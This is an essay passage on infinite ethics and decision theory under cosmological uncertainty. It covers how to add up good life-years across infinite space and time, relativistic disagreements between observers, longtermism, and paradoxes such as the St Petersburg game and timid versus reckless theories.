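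De Blanc's temperature-controlling agent could therefore keep its goal even though its new model contains no atoms. Good life-years are a harder case. Many separate observations can reveal that someone is alive, so "life" may come close to meeting the conditions, but often only the person living a year can tell whether it was good. Wentworth and Lorell note that suitable variables do not always exist. Their guarantee also applies only where the two models' predictions agree, and people often adopt a new theory because its predictions differ. *Math for AI safety* (2026) raises the general question of whether an alien mind could divide the world into concepts that ours cannot express.

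### Totals at a time

Some goals refer to a moment, such as having as many good lives as possible in progress at once. In relativity, which distant events are happening now depends on how the observer is moving. If two people pass in the street at walking pace, one heading towards the Andromeda galaxy and the other away from it, the time there that counts as simultaneous with their meeting differs by about nine days between them. Cosmologists usually use the time on clocks that move with the average expansion, a convention that is sensible for a nearly uniform universe but not required by relativity.

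The running example largely avoids this problem because it counts lives instead of moments. Everyone agrees on how long a life lasts by the clock of the person living it. Someone who travels at 99% of the speed of light for one year by their own clock is away for seven years by Earth's, but has lived at most one good life-year. The total for finitely many lives is the same however we slice history into moments, but if there are infinitely many lives, the choice of slices can affect the sum.

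### Whether duplicates count

Physics could also change our view of how many lives there are. In *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin argue that every history with a nonzero probability happens in infinitely many regions, so there are infinitely many civilisations exactly like ours.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, defends Duplication, the view that two brains in exactly the same state produce two experiences, against Unification, the view that they produce only one. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would create no further pain. In an infinite universe where every possible brain state exists somewhere whatever we do, Unification would also mean that nobody could cause or prevent any experience. Under Unification, a brain might even suddenly stop producing experience because it had entered a sequence of states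 that another brain had already been through.

Bostrom also argues that Unification would make it hard to learn from observation. An infinite universe contains some observers who mistakenly measure the microwave background at 3.1 kelvin. We can still trust our reading of 2.7 kelvin because far more observers get the correct result. Under Unification, identical experiences in different brains are a single experience, so experiences of correct readings need not outnumber experiences of mistaken ones.

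These arguments are strong, and they matter for the running example. If there are finitely many possible lives, Unification makes the total finite, but an infinite universe already contains all of them, so no policy can add another. Under Duplication the total is infinite, but we can still subtract one outcome from another place by place and find a difference.

Duplicating a mind doesn't always give a whole number of experiences, however. Bostrom imagines a computer running a conscious mind, in which someone splits every wire lengthwise with a sheet of insulation. The two halves could then respond to different inputs, so there are two minds. If the insulation is imperfect and signals cross it at random, he argues, the number of experiences can be a fraction.

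Even if a duplicate has its own experience, that experience might add no value. *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe* (Schwitzgebel 2023) describes four views of what an exact repetition is worth. Suppose a civilisation can create either 1,000 exact copies of one good 80-year life or 100 different lives of the same length and quality. The copies have more total value if each counts fully, but the different lives have more if repetitions add nothing.

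| View of repetition | Value of 1,000 copies, in good life-years | Value of 100 different lives |
|---|---|---|
| Linear value: each copy counts in full | 80,000 | 8,000 |
| Diminishing returns: each copy counts half as much as the one before | 160 | 8,000 |
| Equal value: repetition adds nothing | 80 | 8,000 |
| Loss of value: repetition makes things worse | Less than 80 | 8,000 |

Schwitzgebel argues against the last two views with the example of a goldfish that forgets everything after thirty seconds. It swims around a ring-shaped pool every two minutes and has exactly the same enjoyable experiences on each lap. He argues that stopping it would be a loss, however many laps it has completed. He therefore thinks that repetition adds value, perhaps with diminishing returns, and that an infinitely repeating universe would be infinitely valuable as long as the added value does not shrink towards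 zero.

The goldfish example is more convincing about repetition within a life than about extra lives. The goldfish is a single creature with an interest in continuing to live, but Schwitzgebel himself doubts that your distant duplicates would be you. Someone who thinks it is bad to cut a happy life short, but not bad to leave one uncreated, could agree about the goldfish and still give duplicates no value.

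A better objection to the equal-value view is that it fails the stability test. If each of the 1,000 copies briefly sees a dot of light in a slightly different place, they are no longer exact duplicates, and their total value jumps from 80 to 80,000 good life-years. Counting near-duplicates as one life doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to decide how similar the copies must be. Counting every copy in full avoids the jump.

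### What "ever" requires

If time has no last moment, nobody will ever be able to add up the value of all of it. In an example from *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, you gain 10 units of utility if you ever press a certain button and lose 10 if you never do. A trillion days without a press don't show that you never will, because you might press it tomorrow. No computer program can calculate the utility of every possible history, because it would have to answer after reading only a finite part of the history. An agent can still pursue the goal by estimating the probability that it will ever press the button and lowering the estimate each day that it doesn't.

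The total number of good life-years has a similar problem. A finite record sets a lower limit on the total but no upper limit. Two histories that match for 10^100 years can have totals that differ by any amount, so the total is not a continuous function of the history. The total discounted at 1% a year is continuous, because years far enough in the future can add almost nothing to it.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) prove that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function over histories if the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step. Their theorem therefore applies to the discounted total but does not guarantee an optimal policy for the undiscounted one. They also note that goals that depend only on the endless tail of history, such as "good lives never die out for ever", often have no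 optimal policy.

They also consider hypotheses that predict only the first part of a history and then stop. One can treat the missing probability as a chance that the agent dies or as ignorance about what happens next. A universe collapsing toward a big crunch raises a similar question, since general relativity breaks down near the end and cannot be used to predict whether anything follows. If a goal counts only good life-years, a cautious agent can treat ignorance about what follows the same as nothing following, because nothing is the worst case. If the goal also subtracts bad life-years, what follows could be worse than nothing, and the agent has to decide whether time ends or the theory merely no longer applies.

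## Adding up value over infinitely many places and times

Even if everyone agreed on what a good life-year is, adding up infinitely many of them would still be a problem. The worst consequence is infinitarian paralysis, which Bostrom (2011) examines in *Infinite Ethics*. An infinite universe probably contains infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones, and no finite change can make either total larger or smaller. Under a theory on which people should maximise the total, causing a famine and ending one would then be equally good.

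The paralysis does not arise in a finite universe, however large. If a hundred thousand other planets had genocides of their own, preventing one here would still change the total by millions of lives. Using averages instead of totals doesn't help, because a finite change does not move the average of an infinite population either. Even a small chance that the universe is infinite makes the expected total infinite or undefined, whatever anyone does.

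When there are both good and bad lives, the total can also depend on the order in which we add them. Suppose the net numbers of good life-years on an endless row of planets are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. If we add them in that order, the total approaches 0.693. Now take two bad planets after each good one:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + …

Each good planet and the bad one straight after it add up to 1/2, 1/6, 1/10 and so on, so this is the same as

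1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/10 − 1/12 + …

Every term is half the corresponding term of the original series, so the total is now 0.347, although the planets are the same. Reordering the planets can give any total. This happens because the good planets alone add up to infinity and the bad ones to minus infinity. If either sum were finite, the order would not matter.

Lee raises the same puzzle about weight in *A Puzzle about Sums*. It is hard to believe that the weight of a collection could depend on the order in which someone weighs the items. With larger numbers, the totals from different orders differ even more. *On infinite ethics* gives an example in which infinitely many people have a wellbeing of +2 and infinitely many have −1. Alternating between them gives a total of plus infinity, while taking three −1s for every +2 gives minus infinity.

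### Better for someone, worse for no one

We could give up on totals and compare outcomes directly. According to the Pareto principle, an outcome is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for no one. It also seems not to matter who has the good lives. If we can pair up the people in two outcomes so that both members of every pair are equally well off, the outcomes should be equally good. These two principles conflict, but only in infinite populations.

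To prove this, number the people 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give each of them either one good life-year or none.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … |
| Outcome B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |

B is better for persons 3, 7, 11 and so on, and worse for no one, so by Pareto it is better than A. But infinitely many people have a good life-year in each outcome, and infinitely many have none. We can therefore pair the first person who has one in A with the first who has one in B, the second with the second, and so on, and do the same for the people who have none. This leaves nobody out, so A and B should be equally good, which contradicts Pareto.

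Most philosophers who work on the problem keep Pareto and weaken the other principle, so that it requires indifference only to swaps among finitely many people. Wilkinson (2020) argues in *Infinite aggregation* that this is impartial enough. Impartiality requires indifference between equally large groups of beneficiaries, but two infinite groups need not count as equally large just because we can pair off their members.

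William Zame and Luc Lauwers have shown that any explicit rule that satisfies even the weaker principle, along with Pareto, leaves some pairs of infinite outcomes unranked and so fails the comparability test. Wilkinson accepts this and looks for a rule that can at least rank the outcomes real people have to choose between.

Applying Pareto to people can also conflict with applying it to times. Suppose an endless series of people will live in the same room, one after another. Under one policy each lives for 100 years with a wellbeing of 10 a year, and under the other each lives for 1,000 years with a wellbeing of 9 a year. The second policy is better for every person, who gets 9,000 units instead of 1,000, but the first is better at every time. *On infinite ethics* favours giving people priority over times in cases like this.

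Wilkinson prefers to apply Pareto to places and times, because applying it to people leaves too many outcomes unranked. Suppose an endless line of people face death, and you can let either every second person die (call this Half) or every fifth (Fifth). Fifth seems clearly better. But infinitely many people die either way, so we can rearrange the same people along the line to get two new outcomes, Half* and Fifth*, with the same patterns of deaths but different people in each position.

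The people can be arranged so that everyone who dies in Half* also dies in Fifth, along with others, and everyone who dies in Half also dies in Fifth*, along with others. By Pareto for people, Half* is better than Fifth, and Half is better than Fifth*. If Fifth were at least as good as Half, Fifth* would have to be at least as good as Half*, because only the names have changed. The ranking would then be circular, running from Fifth to Half to Fifth* to Half* and back to Fifth. A similar rearrangement rules out Half being at least as good as Fifth, so the two are incomparable.

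### Overtaking and expanding regions

Counting value by time or place lets us compare many more outcomes. The simplest method is overtaking, which ranks one outcome above another if its running total is always higher from some date on. In one of Bostrom's examples, an immortal person can have either days worth 3, 2, 3, 2 and so on, or days worth 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on.

| Total after day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
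|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days worth 3, 2, 3, 2, … | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| Days worth 4, 0, 4, 0, … | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 12 |

The first life is ahead from the fourth day on, so it is better. Overtaking assumes that there is a first moment to count from and that everyone agrees on what has happened so far.

If the immortal person has always existed, there is no first day to start adding from. Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed in 1997 that we start from any bounded region of time or space and expand it. One outcome is better than another if, whichever region we start from, its total value in the region eventually becomes larger and stays larger however we expand the region further. The days worth 3 and 2 are still better by this rule, because they contain more value over every unbroken stretch of at least four days. The rule assumes that value belongs to places and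 times, which have a natural order that people lack. Wilkinson's version uses growing spheres in space and time, and requires the result to be the same for every centre.

The main objection to these rules is that their rankings depend on how value is arranged. In an endless hotel with happy guests in two of every three rooms, the guests can swap rooms so that only one room in three has a happy guest. Nobody arrives, leaves or feels any different, but by Vallentyne and Kagan's rule the hotel is now worse.

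*On infinite ethics* gives a more alarming case. Suppose happy planets lie one light-year apart in an endless row, and someone moves them closer together by one part in a billion. This fits one more happy planet into every billion light-years. If the same person also creates a million miserable planets, the extra happy ones outnumber them once we count past 10^15 light-years. The rule therefore favours doing both, though moving the planets benefits nobody. Wilkinson accepts results like this in order to be able to say that killing every fifth person is better than killing every second person.

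Other methods give an infinite outcome a value of its own instead of only comparing it with another. One uses value density, the average value per unit of space and time. But a finite benefit doesn't change the density, so the paralysis returns. Another uses hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite ones. If we represent each outcome by its running totals, adding two good life-years to an infinite outcome raises its hyperreal value by exactly two.

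Some hyperreal values depend on an arbitrary choice. If the days are worth 1, −2, 1 and then repeat, the running total goes 1, −1, 0 and then repeats. The hyperreal total can be more than, less than or equal to zero, depending on which infinite sets of days we treat as "almost all" days. Bostrom considers the hyperreal approach the most powerful way of changing how we add up value, but it fails the comparability test in such cases.

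### Two observers, two rankings

Measuring time or distance causes another problem, because observers in relative motion measure them differently. Wilkinson shows in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* that these observers would therefore rank outcomes differently.

Suppose a colony will last forever and produce a million good life-years in every year of its own time. Policy A leaves it where it is. Policy B sets it moving at 60% of the speed of light, without harming anyone. According to relativity, a moving clock runs at √(1 − 0.6²), or 0.8, times its normal rate, so an observer who stays behind would find that the moving colony produces less each year. But an observer who travels with the moving colony can treat it as at rest, and would find that the colony under policy A produces less each year instead.

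| Good life-years in the first 100 years, by clocks that | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 100 million | 80 million |
| Travel with the moving colony | 80 million | 100 million |

However long we count, A is ahead by one set of clocks and B by the other. Counting over expanding spheres in space and time gives the same disagreement. We could let each agent use their own clocks, but then an agent could make an outcome better just by speeding up. We could instead rank one outcome above another only when all observers agree, but that would leave A and B unranked. The same would happen at any speed above zero.

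Wilkinson's fix uses proper time, the time a clock would measure travelling from one event to the other at constant speed. If the events are t years and x light-years apart, the proper time between them is √(t² − x²), and all observers agree on it. The colony's hundredth anniversary is 100 years of proper time from its departure under either policy. Therefore, if we count everything within a given proper time of the departure, A and B are always equal.

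Proper time has the drawback of being zero between any two events that a light signal can connect. Suppose policy C sends a radio message to the right along an endless row of planets one light-year apart, policy D sends it to the left, and each planet gains one good life-year when the message arrives. All the gains are at zero proper time from the sending, so even the smallest region contains infinitely many of them.

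To avoid this, Wilkinson starts counting from a point in the sender's past. If that point is one year before the sending, a planet x light-years away receives the message x + 1 years after the start, at a proper time of √((x + 1)² − x²) = √(2x + 1) years. A region extending to 10 years of proper time contains 49 planets in each direction, and one extending to 100 years contains 4,999. C and D are equal at every stage, as they should be.

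Wilkinson's final rule ranks one outcome above another if some starting point puts it permanently ahead and none puts it permanently behind. It ranks two outcomes as equal if some starting point makes them permanently equal and none puts either permanently ahead.

By the rule as written, C and D are incomparable rather than equal. Wilkinson is wrong that any starting point in the sender's past gives the same result. Suppose we start five years before the sending and three light-years to the right. The proper time is then √(16x + 16) for planets on the right and √(4x + 16) for those on the left, so a region of 100 years contains 624 planets on the right and 2,496 on the left. D stays ahead by a factor of four, and the mirror-image starting point puts C ahead by the same factor.

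This happens because travelling from the starting point to the sender requires a particular speed, here 60% of the speed of light. Choosing a starting point therefore amounts to choosing who is at rest. A and B have the same problem in a milder form. If we start ten years before the departure, at the place where the colony would stay, A is permanently ahead by about two and a half years' output. Other starting points favour B.

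We could allow only starting points from which the sender is at rest relative to the average expansion of the universe. C and D would then be equal, but if the colony is also at rest in that sense, A would be slightly better than B merely because its colony stays at rest. Wilkinson conjectures that the method also works in curved space-time, including the de Sitter space that a cosmological constant leads to. If there is a permanent event horizon, C and D are easy to compare anyway, because the message can reach only finitely many planets.

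### Ignoring what no choice changes

Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, rely on this kind of finiteness to defend longtermism. They use a principle called Sum of Differences, which formalises the idea of subtracting one outcome from another place by place. If the differences add up to the same positive number in every order, or to infinity in every order, the first outcome is better. For example:

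| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| Second outcome | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |
| Difference | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | … |

Both totals are infinite, but the differences add up to 1, so the first outcome is better. When outcomes are uncertain, Tarsney and Wilkinson use the difference a choice makes to the probability of each amount of value at each place.

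When Sum of Differences gives an answer, almost every other proposal for comparing infinite outcomes agrees with it. So longtermists do not need to choose between overtaking, expanding regions and the other methods as long as their actions make a difference only in a finite region. They can calculate as if nothing existed outside that region, and the usual arguments for longtermism are unaffected.

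Bostrom had considered a similar proposal, to count only the changes an action causes. One of his objections was that people would then have a duty to do good even though doing so would not make the world better. Sum of Differences avoids this objection because it counts the outcome itself as better, even though the total value is not larger.

Tarsney and Wilkinson need the effects of any action to be confined to a finite region, and they appeal to the speed of light and the heat death of the universe, which together would set that limit. This is plausible if dark energy is a cosmological constant. But if dark energy fades, a society that follows Freeman Dyson's hibernation schedule could live forever, and founding one would make an infinite difference.

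The differences can extend over infinitely many places and times, as long as they have a finite sum in every order. For example, in the two-state model of recurrence, saving a region makes it slightly more likely to be alive in every later century, but the extra life adds up to only 99 centuries.

### Influence without bound

There may be many more effects than this. Schwitzgebel's essay *Almost Everything You Do Causes Almost Everything* (2021) begins with the example of raising your hand. Light then reflects from your hand differently, and some of that light escapes into space. Each photon eventually hits something, such as a hydrogen atom or the surface of a planet, and may change it. Schwitzgebel thinks it plausible that most actions have infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones. If so, the differences between two outcomes have no total that is independent of the order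 in which they are added, and Sum of Differences cannot rank the outcomes.

Tarsney and Wilkinson answer that only predictable effects matter to a choice. Present actions might influence which Boltzmann brains form after the heat death of the universe, but nobody can know how. The probability that a particular brain will form at a particular place is therefore the same for every option.

This is a good answer if the differences are exactly zero, but not if they are only very small. If an action raised the chance of a good life-year by 10^-100 at each of infinitely many places, its expected benefit would be infinite and would outweigh any effects nearby. If it raised the chance at infinitely many places and lowered it at infinitely many others, the order of adding would matter again. The slightest evidence about distant effects could therefore change the ranking, so the goal fails the stability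 test.

Some infinite effects would also be predictable. Our descendants might learn to create new universes or complete infinitely many computations in a finite time. Tarsney and Wilkinson doubt that either is likely, but a policy that helps humanity survive makes both more likely. They consider several ways a policy could affect an infinite future population.

| Effect of the policy | Can we rank it by summing differences? |
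|---|---|
| People with good lives are more likely to exist | Yes, the policy is better |
| An endless mixture of good and bad lives is more likely to exist | No |
| Different people exist, with the same mixture of good and bad lives | No |
| Levels of wellbeing are more likely to be 2, 6, 2, 6, … than 3, 4, 3, 4, … | No |

Comparing averages over expanding regions could settle the last case, because the average is 4 for the first pattern and 3.5 for the second. But that brings back the question of which regions to use. The difficult cases are also the ones longtermists care about most, since an everyday choice like what to have for breakfast probably has no predictable effect on whether humanity survives. Tarsney and Wilkinson conclude that infinite effects either strengthen the case for longtermism or leave many important choices without a best option. They would see the second result as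 a good reason to reject the theory of value behind it.

### Every possible history

In *Every History*, Knutzen doubts that anyone can improve an infinite universe as a whole, even by doing good in a finite region. Like Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, Knutzen starts from the idea that every possible finite history happens somewhere in an infinite universe. Suppose you can help someone called Ayumi, and your near-duplicates elsewhere help their own Ayumis two times out of three. Your choice determines whether you live in a history where Ayumi gets your help. But whatever you choose, infinitely many of your near-duplicates will help and infinitely many will not, and the proportion who help will stay at two thirds because it depends on the laws of physics.

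Knutzen accepts that a rule like Tarsney and Wilkinson's may rank helping above not helping, but objects that the rule doesn't explain why an impartial agent should care. In some histories humanity dies out this century, and in others it survives for billions of years. Which of these is ours seems not to matter from what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "the point of view of the universe". Knutzen therefore thinks goals need a location, as in "promote value around here". "Here" could be as large as the whole region anyone on Earth can affect.

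The argument assumes that the value of a universe depends only on which kinds of history it contains and in what proportions. This assumption is much like the principle that it doesn't matter who has the good lives, which conflicts with Pareto. Someone who keeps Pareto can reply that if you help Ayumi, she is better off and nobody is worse off, so the universe is better. If you don't help her, her duplicates don't make up for her loss, because their lives go the same way whatever you do. An impartial agent can therefore care about Ayumi as much as anyone else, and help her because she is the one within reach.

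Knutzen limits the argument to finite histories, which matters if the future is endless. Suppose each region can go one of two ways in every century, forever. We can number the regions 1, 2, 3 and so on, but Georg Cantor proved that no numbered list can contain every endless sequence of two symbols. Some endless histories therefore never happen, even though every finite part of them does, and your choice could decide whether a particular one ever happens. Your choice still wouldn't change the proportions of the finite histories.

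### Expanding regions in ethics and cosmology

Vallentyne and Kagan's expanding regions resemble the cutoffs that cosmologists use to define probabilities in an eternally inflating universe. Both methods count within a finite region and then let it grow. The answer can depend on the region's shape, and relativity provides no single correct clock for drawing its boundary.

Cosmologists count two kinds of event in one history and take the ratio, while philosophers take the difference in value between two possible histories. One extra good life-year has no effect on the limit of a ratio, but it permanently changes the difference. If two policies differ only in a finite region, every expansion eventually covers that region, so the expansion's shape does not affect the comparison. Cosmologists can also test a cutoff by comparing its predictions with what we observe, while philosophers can test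 an expansion only against judgments about cases such as the endless hotel.

The shape of the region matters most when the number of events grows exponentially. In a four-dimensional sphere with a radius of 1,000 years, only about 0.4% of the volume is within a year of the edge, and this share shrinks as the sphere grows. In the toy multiverse, where inflating volume grows as e^(3Ht), 95% of the regions that form before a cutoff form in the last 1/H before it, however late the cutoff is.

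Ethical comparisons have the same problem if a policy's effects grow exponentially. Suppose a civilisation could create a new inflating region like the toy multiverse. Doing so would add the net value of everything inside the region, and this total falls towards minus infinity if we count by clock time but rises towards plus infinity if we count by how much space has stretched. The choice between these ways of counting would determine whether creating the region was infinitely good or bad.

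## Choosing when the correct cosmology is unknown

Even if everyone agreed on how to count good life-years in each kind of universe, a civilisation would have to choose its policies before it knew which kind it lived in. The usual method is to give each possibility a probability and maximise the expected total. This works well when every possible total is finite and the list of possibilities is short.

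Suppose a civilisation thinks three futures are possible. The universe may recollapse in 20 billion years. A cosmological constant may limit the reachable matter and energy, so that life eventually ends. Or dark energy may fade, so that a society on Freeman Dyson's hibernation schedule could live forever. Policy A uses all the available energy to support lives as soon as it can. Policy B keeps a tenth of the energy in reserve, which is wasted in the first two futures but supports endless life in the third.

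| Future | Credence | Good life-years under A | Under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recollapse in 20 billion years | 10% | 10^50 | 0.9 × 10^50 |
| Horizon-limited and finite | 85% | 10^58 | 0.9 × 10^58 |
| Endless computation | 5% | 10^58 | Infinite |

These numbers are only illustrative. If we leave out the third future and rescale the other credences, A is better, with an expected total of about 9 × 10^57 against 8 × 10^57 for B. If we include it, B's expected total is infinite, because 5% of infinity is still infinity, and so is a billionth of it. Raising the credence in endless computation from zero to one in a billion therefore reverses the ranking, even though B almost certainly wastes 10^57 good life-years. This is the clearest failure of the stability test so far.

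The civilisation could prevent the reversal by giving endless computation a probability of exactly zero. But then no evidence could raise that probability, because updating multiplies the old probability by some factor, and zero times anything is zero. *On infinite ethics* argues for this reason that everyone should give infinite outcomes some credence.

Policy A also has a tiny chance of an infinite total, because someone living under it might discover another way to live forever. The two policies then tie with each other and with a policy that wastes 99% of the energy but leaves the same discovery possible.

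The running example counts only good life-years. If we subtract bad ones, the expected total may be undefined. Suppose the 5% consists of a 4% chance of endless good life and a 1% chance of endless misery. The expected total is then infinity minus infinity. It makes no difference that good life is four times as likely, because infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity.

We could instead rank policies by their chance of an infinite good and use finite totals only to break ties. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) calls this "infinity obsession". It ranks a 5.0000001% chance of endless life, with nothing otherwise, above a 5% chance of endless life, with a vast utopia otherwise. The ranking would be the same if the infinite good were only, in an example from *On infinite ethics*, one barely conscious, slightly happy lizard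 floating in space forever.

### The St Petersburg and Pasadena games

Expected values can be infinite even when every possible outcome is finite. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The chance of stopping at toss n is 1/2^n and the prize is 2^n dollars, so each of the infinitely many possible stopping points adds $1 to the expected value. Yet the player has a 75% chance of winning no more than $4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* notes that it seems absurd to pay millions to play, although this is not strictly a paradox because it contains no contradiction.

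The same game can arise even if the universe is certain to end. In the axion model of dark energy, a negative cosmological constant causes a crunch, and the universe's lifespan grows roughly as one over the square root of the constant's size. Suppose a civilisation's yearly output of good life-years grows in proportion to time. Its total output then grows as the square of the lifespan, so halving the constant's size doubles the total. If we spread our credence evenly over small values, the constant's size is half as likely to lie between 0.005 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.02. Each further step towards zero also halves the probability and doubles the total, so the expected number of good life-years is infinite even though every universe under consideration ends.

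Russell and Isaacs (2020) show in *Infinite Prospects* that a St Petersburg ticket has no fair price for someone who values every dollar equally. If the game stopped after n tosses, the ticket would be worth n dollars, so the full ticket is worth more than any finite sum. But the ticket always pays a finite sum, so a price greater than every finite sum would be too high.

They describe a woman called Lin who owns such a ticket. A stranger offers to swap it for a ticket based on a different coin and to add $100. Lin spends $50 travelling to make the swap, then learns that the stranger's ticket has won only $16. Her own coin has not been tossed, so she values her ticket above any finite sum. She keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had won, so staying at home was certain to be better. A civilisation choosing between two regions with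 St Petersburg prospects could make the same mistake, because once it had surveyed either region it would prefer the other.

Comparing two games outcome by outcome sometimes helps. If a second game uses the same coin and always pays a dollar more, it is better by exactly a dollar, even though both expected values are infinite. But if the games use different coins, the average difference is undefined.

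In the Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek introduced in *Vexing expectations*, the player wins 2^n/n dollars if the game stops at an odd-numbered toss n, and loses that amount if n is even. The contributions to the expected value are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on, the same series that gave a row of planets a total of 0.693 in one order and 0.347 in another. Reordering the table of payoffs can make the game seem worth any amount without changing the game itself.

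Nover and Hájek conclude that decision theory gives no answer about whether to play. *Putting Expectations in Order* (2022) replies that decision theory gives several conflicting answers, and that these should depend on the order of the outcomes. That is reasonable for coin tosses, which happen in a sequence, but possible cosmologies have no such sequence. We could list them from shortest-lived to longest-lived, or from most to least probable, and the two lists could give different expected totals.

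### If current physics is wrong

Sandberg and Manheim argue that physics limits the value anyone can create. If they were certainly right, none of this would matter. Critics replied that there is some chance current physics is wrong in a way that allows infinite value, which is enough to make the expected value infinite. One critic put this chance above one in a thousand, too high to dismiss.

Sandberg and Manheim accept that they cannot refute this objection but give two reasons to doubt it. New theories usually refine old ones, as Einstein's theory explained gravity further instead of abolishing it. New physics has also tended to tighten limits, since relativity and quantum mechanics rule out things that classical mechanics allowed. They concede a very small chance of infinite value but argue that this chance may be irrelevant to decisions.

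The history of this subject gives their second reason less support. When Dyson wrote in 1979, endless life on finite energy looked possible. The discovery of accelerating expansion made it look impossible, and fading dark energy would make it look possible again. A constant w slightly above −1 might also be enough for endless computation, without new laws of physics.

Sandberg and Manheim's smallest meaningful probability doesn't exclude endless computation either. They put this minimum at about one in e^(10^123), based on the number of quantum states of the visible universe, and a probability of one in a billion is far larger than that.

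They make a better argument when they question why anyone should maximise expected value here. Someone might prefer a certain $100 to a 60% chance of $200, but take the gamble if similar offers kept coming, because repeated gambles would almost certainly end up paying more than taking $100 each time. The laws of physics don't change from one choice to the next, so gains and losses from betting on them wouldn't average out in this way. This removes one common reason for letting a small chance of infinity decide everything, though it leaves open what rule to follow instead.

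The physicist Adrian Kent thinks the chance of a revolution in physics is substantial. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (Kent 2026) gives three independent reasons to look beyond quantum theory. The theory does not define precisely what its probabilities are probabilities of, nobody has shown that gravity is quantum, and physics has no account of consciousness. Kent assigns 25% credence to laws that favour some whole histories of the universe over others, 25% to gravity not being quantum, and 10% to measurements that reveal more than quantum theory allows. Kent has also bet a colleague one case of wine against a hundred that physics will go beyond standard measurement theory by 2040.

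Kent admits that many physicists would give lower credences, but replies that scientists have always been overconfident in the theories of their day. These credences matter here because the limits on storing and processing information depend on quantum theory. Kent gives a 4% credence to new measurements making computers much more powerful in principle, but that is far less than infinite power, and Kent does not argue for infinite value. Still, if there were a 10% chance that the quantum limits fail, and one in a million replacement theories allowed infinite computation, the combined chance would be 10^-7, a hundred times the credence that reversed the ranking of A and B.

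Kent also warns about "Pascal's mugging", in which many very improbable hypotheses with enormous stakes override sensible decisions. Before acting on such a hypothesis, Kent wants a minimum for its probability, a maximum for its impact, and a survey of rival hypotheses that score as highly. An infinite stake can never meet these requirements, because it has no maximum and every rival with an infinite stake and a nonzero probability scores just as highly.

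### Timid and reckless theories

Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of handling tiny chances of vast value has a serious drawback. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for a 99.8% chance of 100 years, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999, which seems a very good deal. After 50,000 exchanges, the chance of getting any extra years is below 10^-21.

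A "timid" theory rejects one of these exchanges, however many years the devil adds. A "reckless" theory prefers the almost hopeless final ticket to the certain year. The only other option is to deny that a series of improvements must end in something better than the starting point. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to deny this, though they think their argument should make people a little more willing to.

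The most common timid theory gives utility an upper limit. Suppose N good life-years have utility N/(N + K), which is a half when N equals K and approaches 1 as N grows. An endless future then has a utility of 1, and a one-in-a-billion chance of it adds at most a billionth to any policy's expected utility. Small changes in credence therefore have small effects on expected utility. But the choice between A and B depends on K, which someone has to choose. In the table, the chance of recollapse stays at 10%.

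| Good life-years at which utility reaches half its limit (K) | Credence in endless computation needed to prefer B |
|---|---|
| 10^20 | No possible credence is enough |
| 10^58 | 4.5% |
| 10^90 | 9 × 10^-34 |

If K is 10^20, the two longer futures are so close to the limit under either policy that only the recollapse matters. Even a one-in-a-million chance of recollapse would make A better. Timid theories can therefore also make the choice depend on a very unlikely outcome, but a bad one instead of a good one.

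Beckstead and Thomas describe other problems with a limit on utility. If enough good lives had already been lived in distant galaxies, total utility would be near the limit, and greatly improving the lives of everyone in extreme poverty would have almost no value. A limit also implies extreme caution. Suppose a coin toss will give you either 10^10 happy years or an hour of misery, and someone offers to raise the prize to 10^80 years if you accept one more second of misery should you lose. With a limit on utility, you should refuse if 10^10 years already takes you close enough to it.

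Russell and Isaacs think a limit on ordinary utility is a stronger restriction than is needed to avoid Lin's mistake. They propose the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if one option is at least as good as another given each possible answer to some question, it should be at least as good before you know the answer, even if the list of possible answers is endless. This rules out any endless sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, such as a million good life-years, then two million, then four million and so on.

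The rule does allow some infinite values. For example, someone might think a trip to the aquarium is infinitely better than a trip to the park. They would then rank plans by the chance of visiting the aquarium and use the chance of visiting the park only to break ties. This person would never repeat Lin's mistake, but they would give up a certain visit to the park for a one-in-a-billion chance of visiting the aquarium, so following the rule does not guarantee stability.

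### Ignoring very small probabilities

Another timid approach is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. In its simplest form, which outcomes it ignores depends on how finely we describe them. "Ten happy years" might have a probability of one half, but each exact way those years could go has a tiny probability, and ignoring every one of them would leave nothing to compare.

Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider ignoring only the best and worst extremes of what might happen, up to some threshold probability, except to break ties. If the threshold is one in a million, the civilisation should choose A when its credence in endless computation is slightly below that, and B when it is slightly above. A tiny change in credence can still reverse the choice, but now at the threshold instead of at zero. The same happens with finite prizes. A chance of 10^80 good lives that is just below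 the threshold is worth no more than a chance of a single good life that is just above it.

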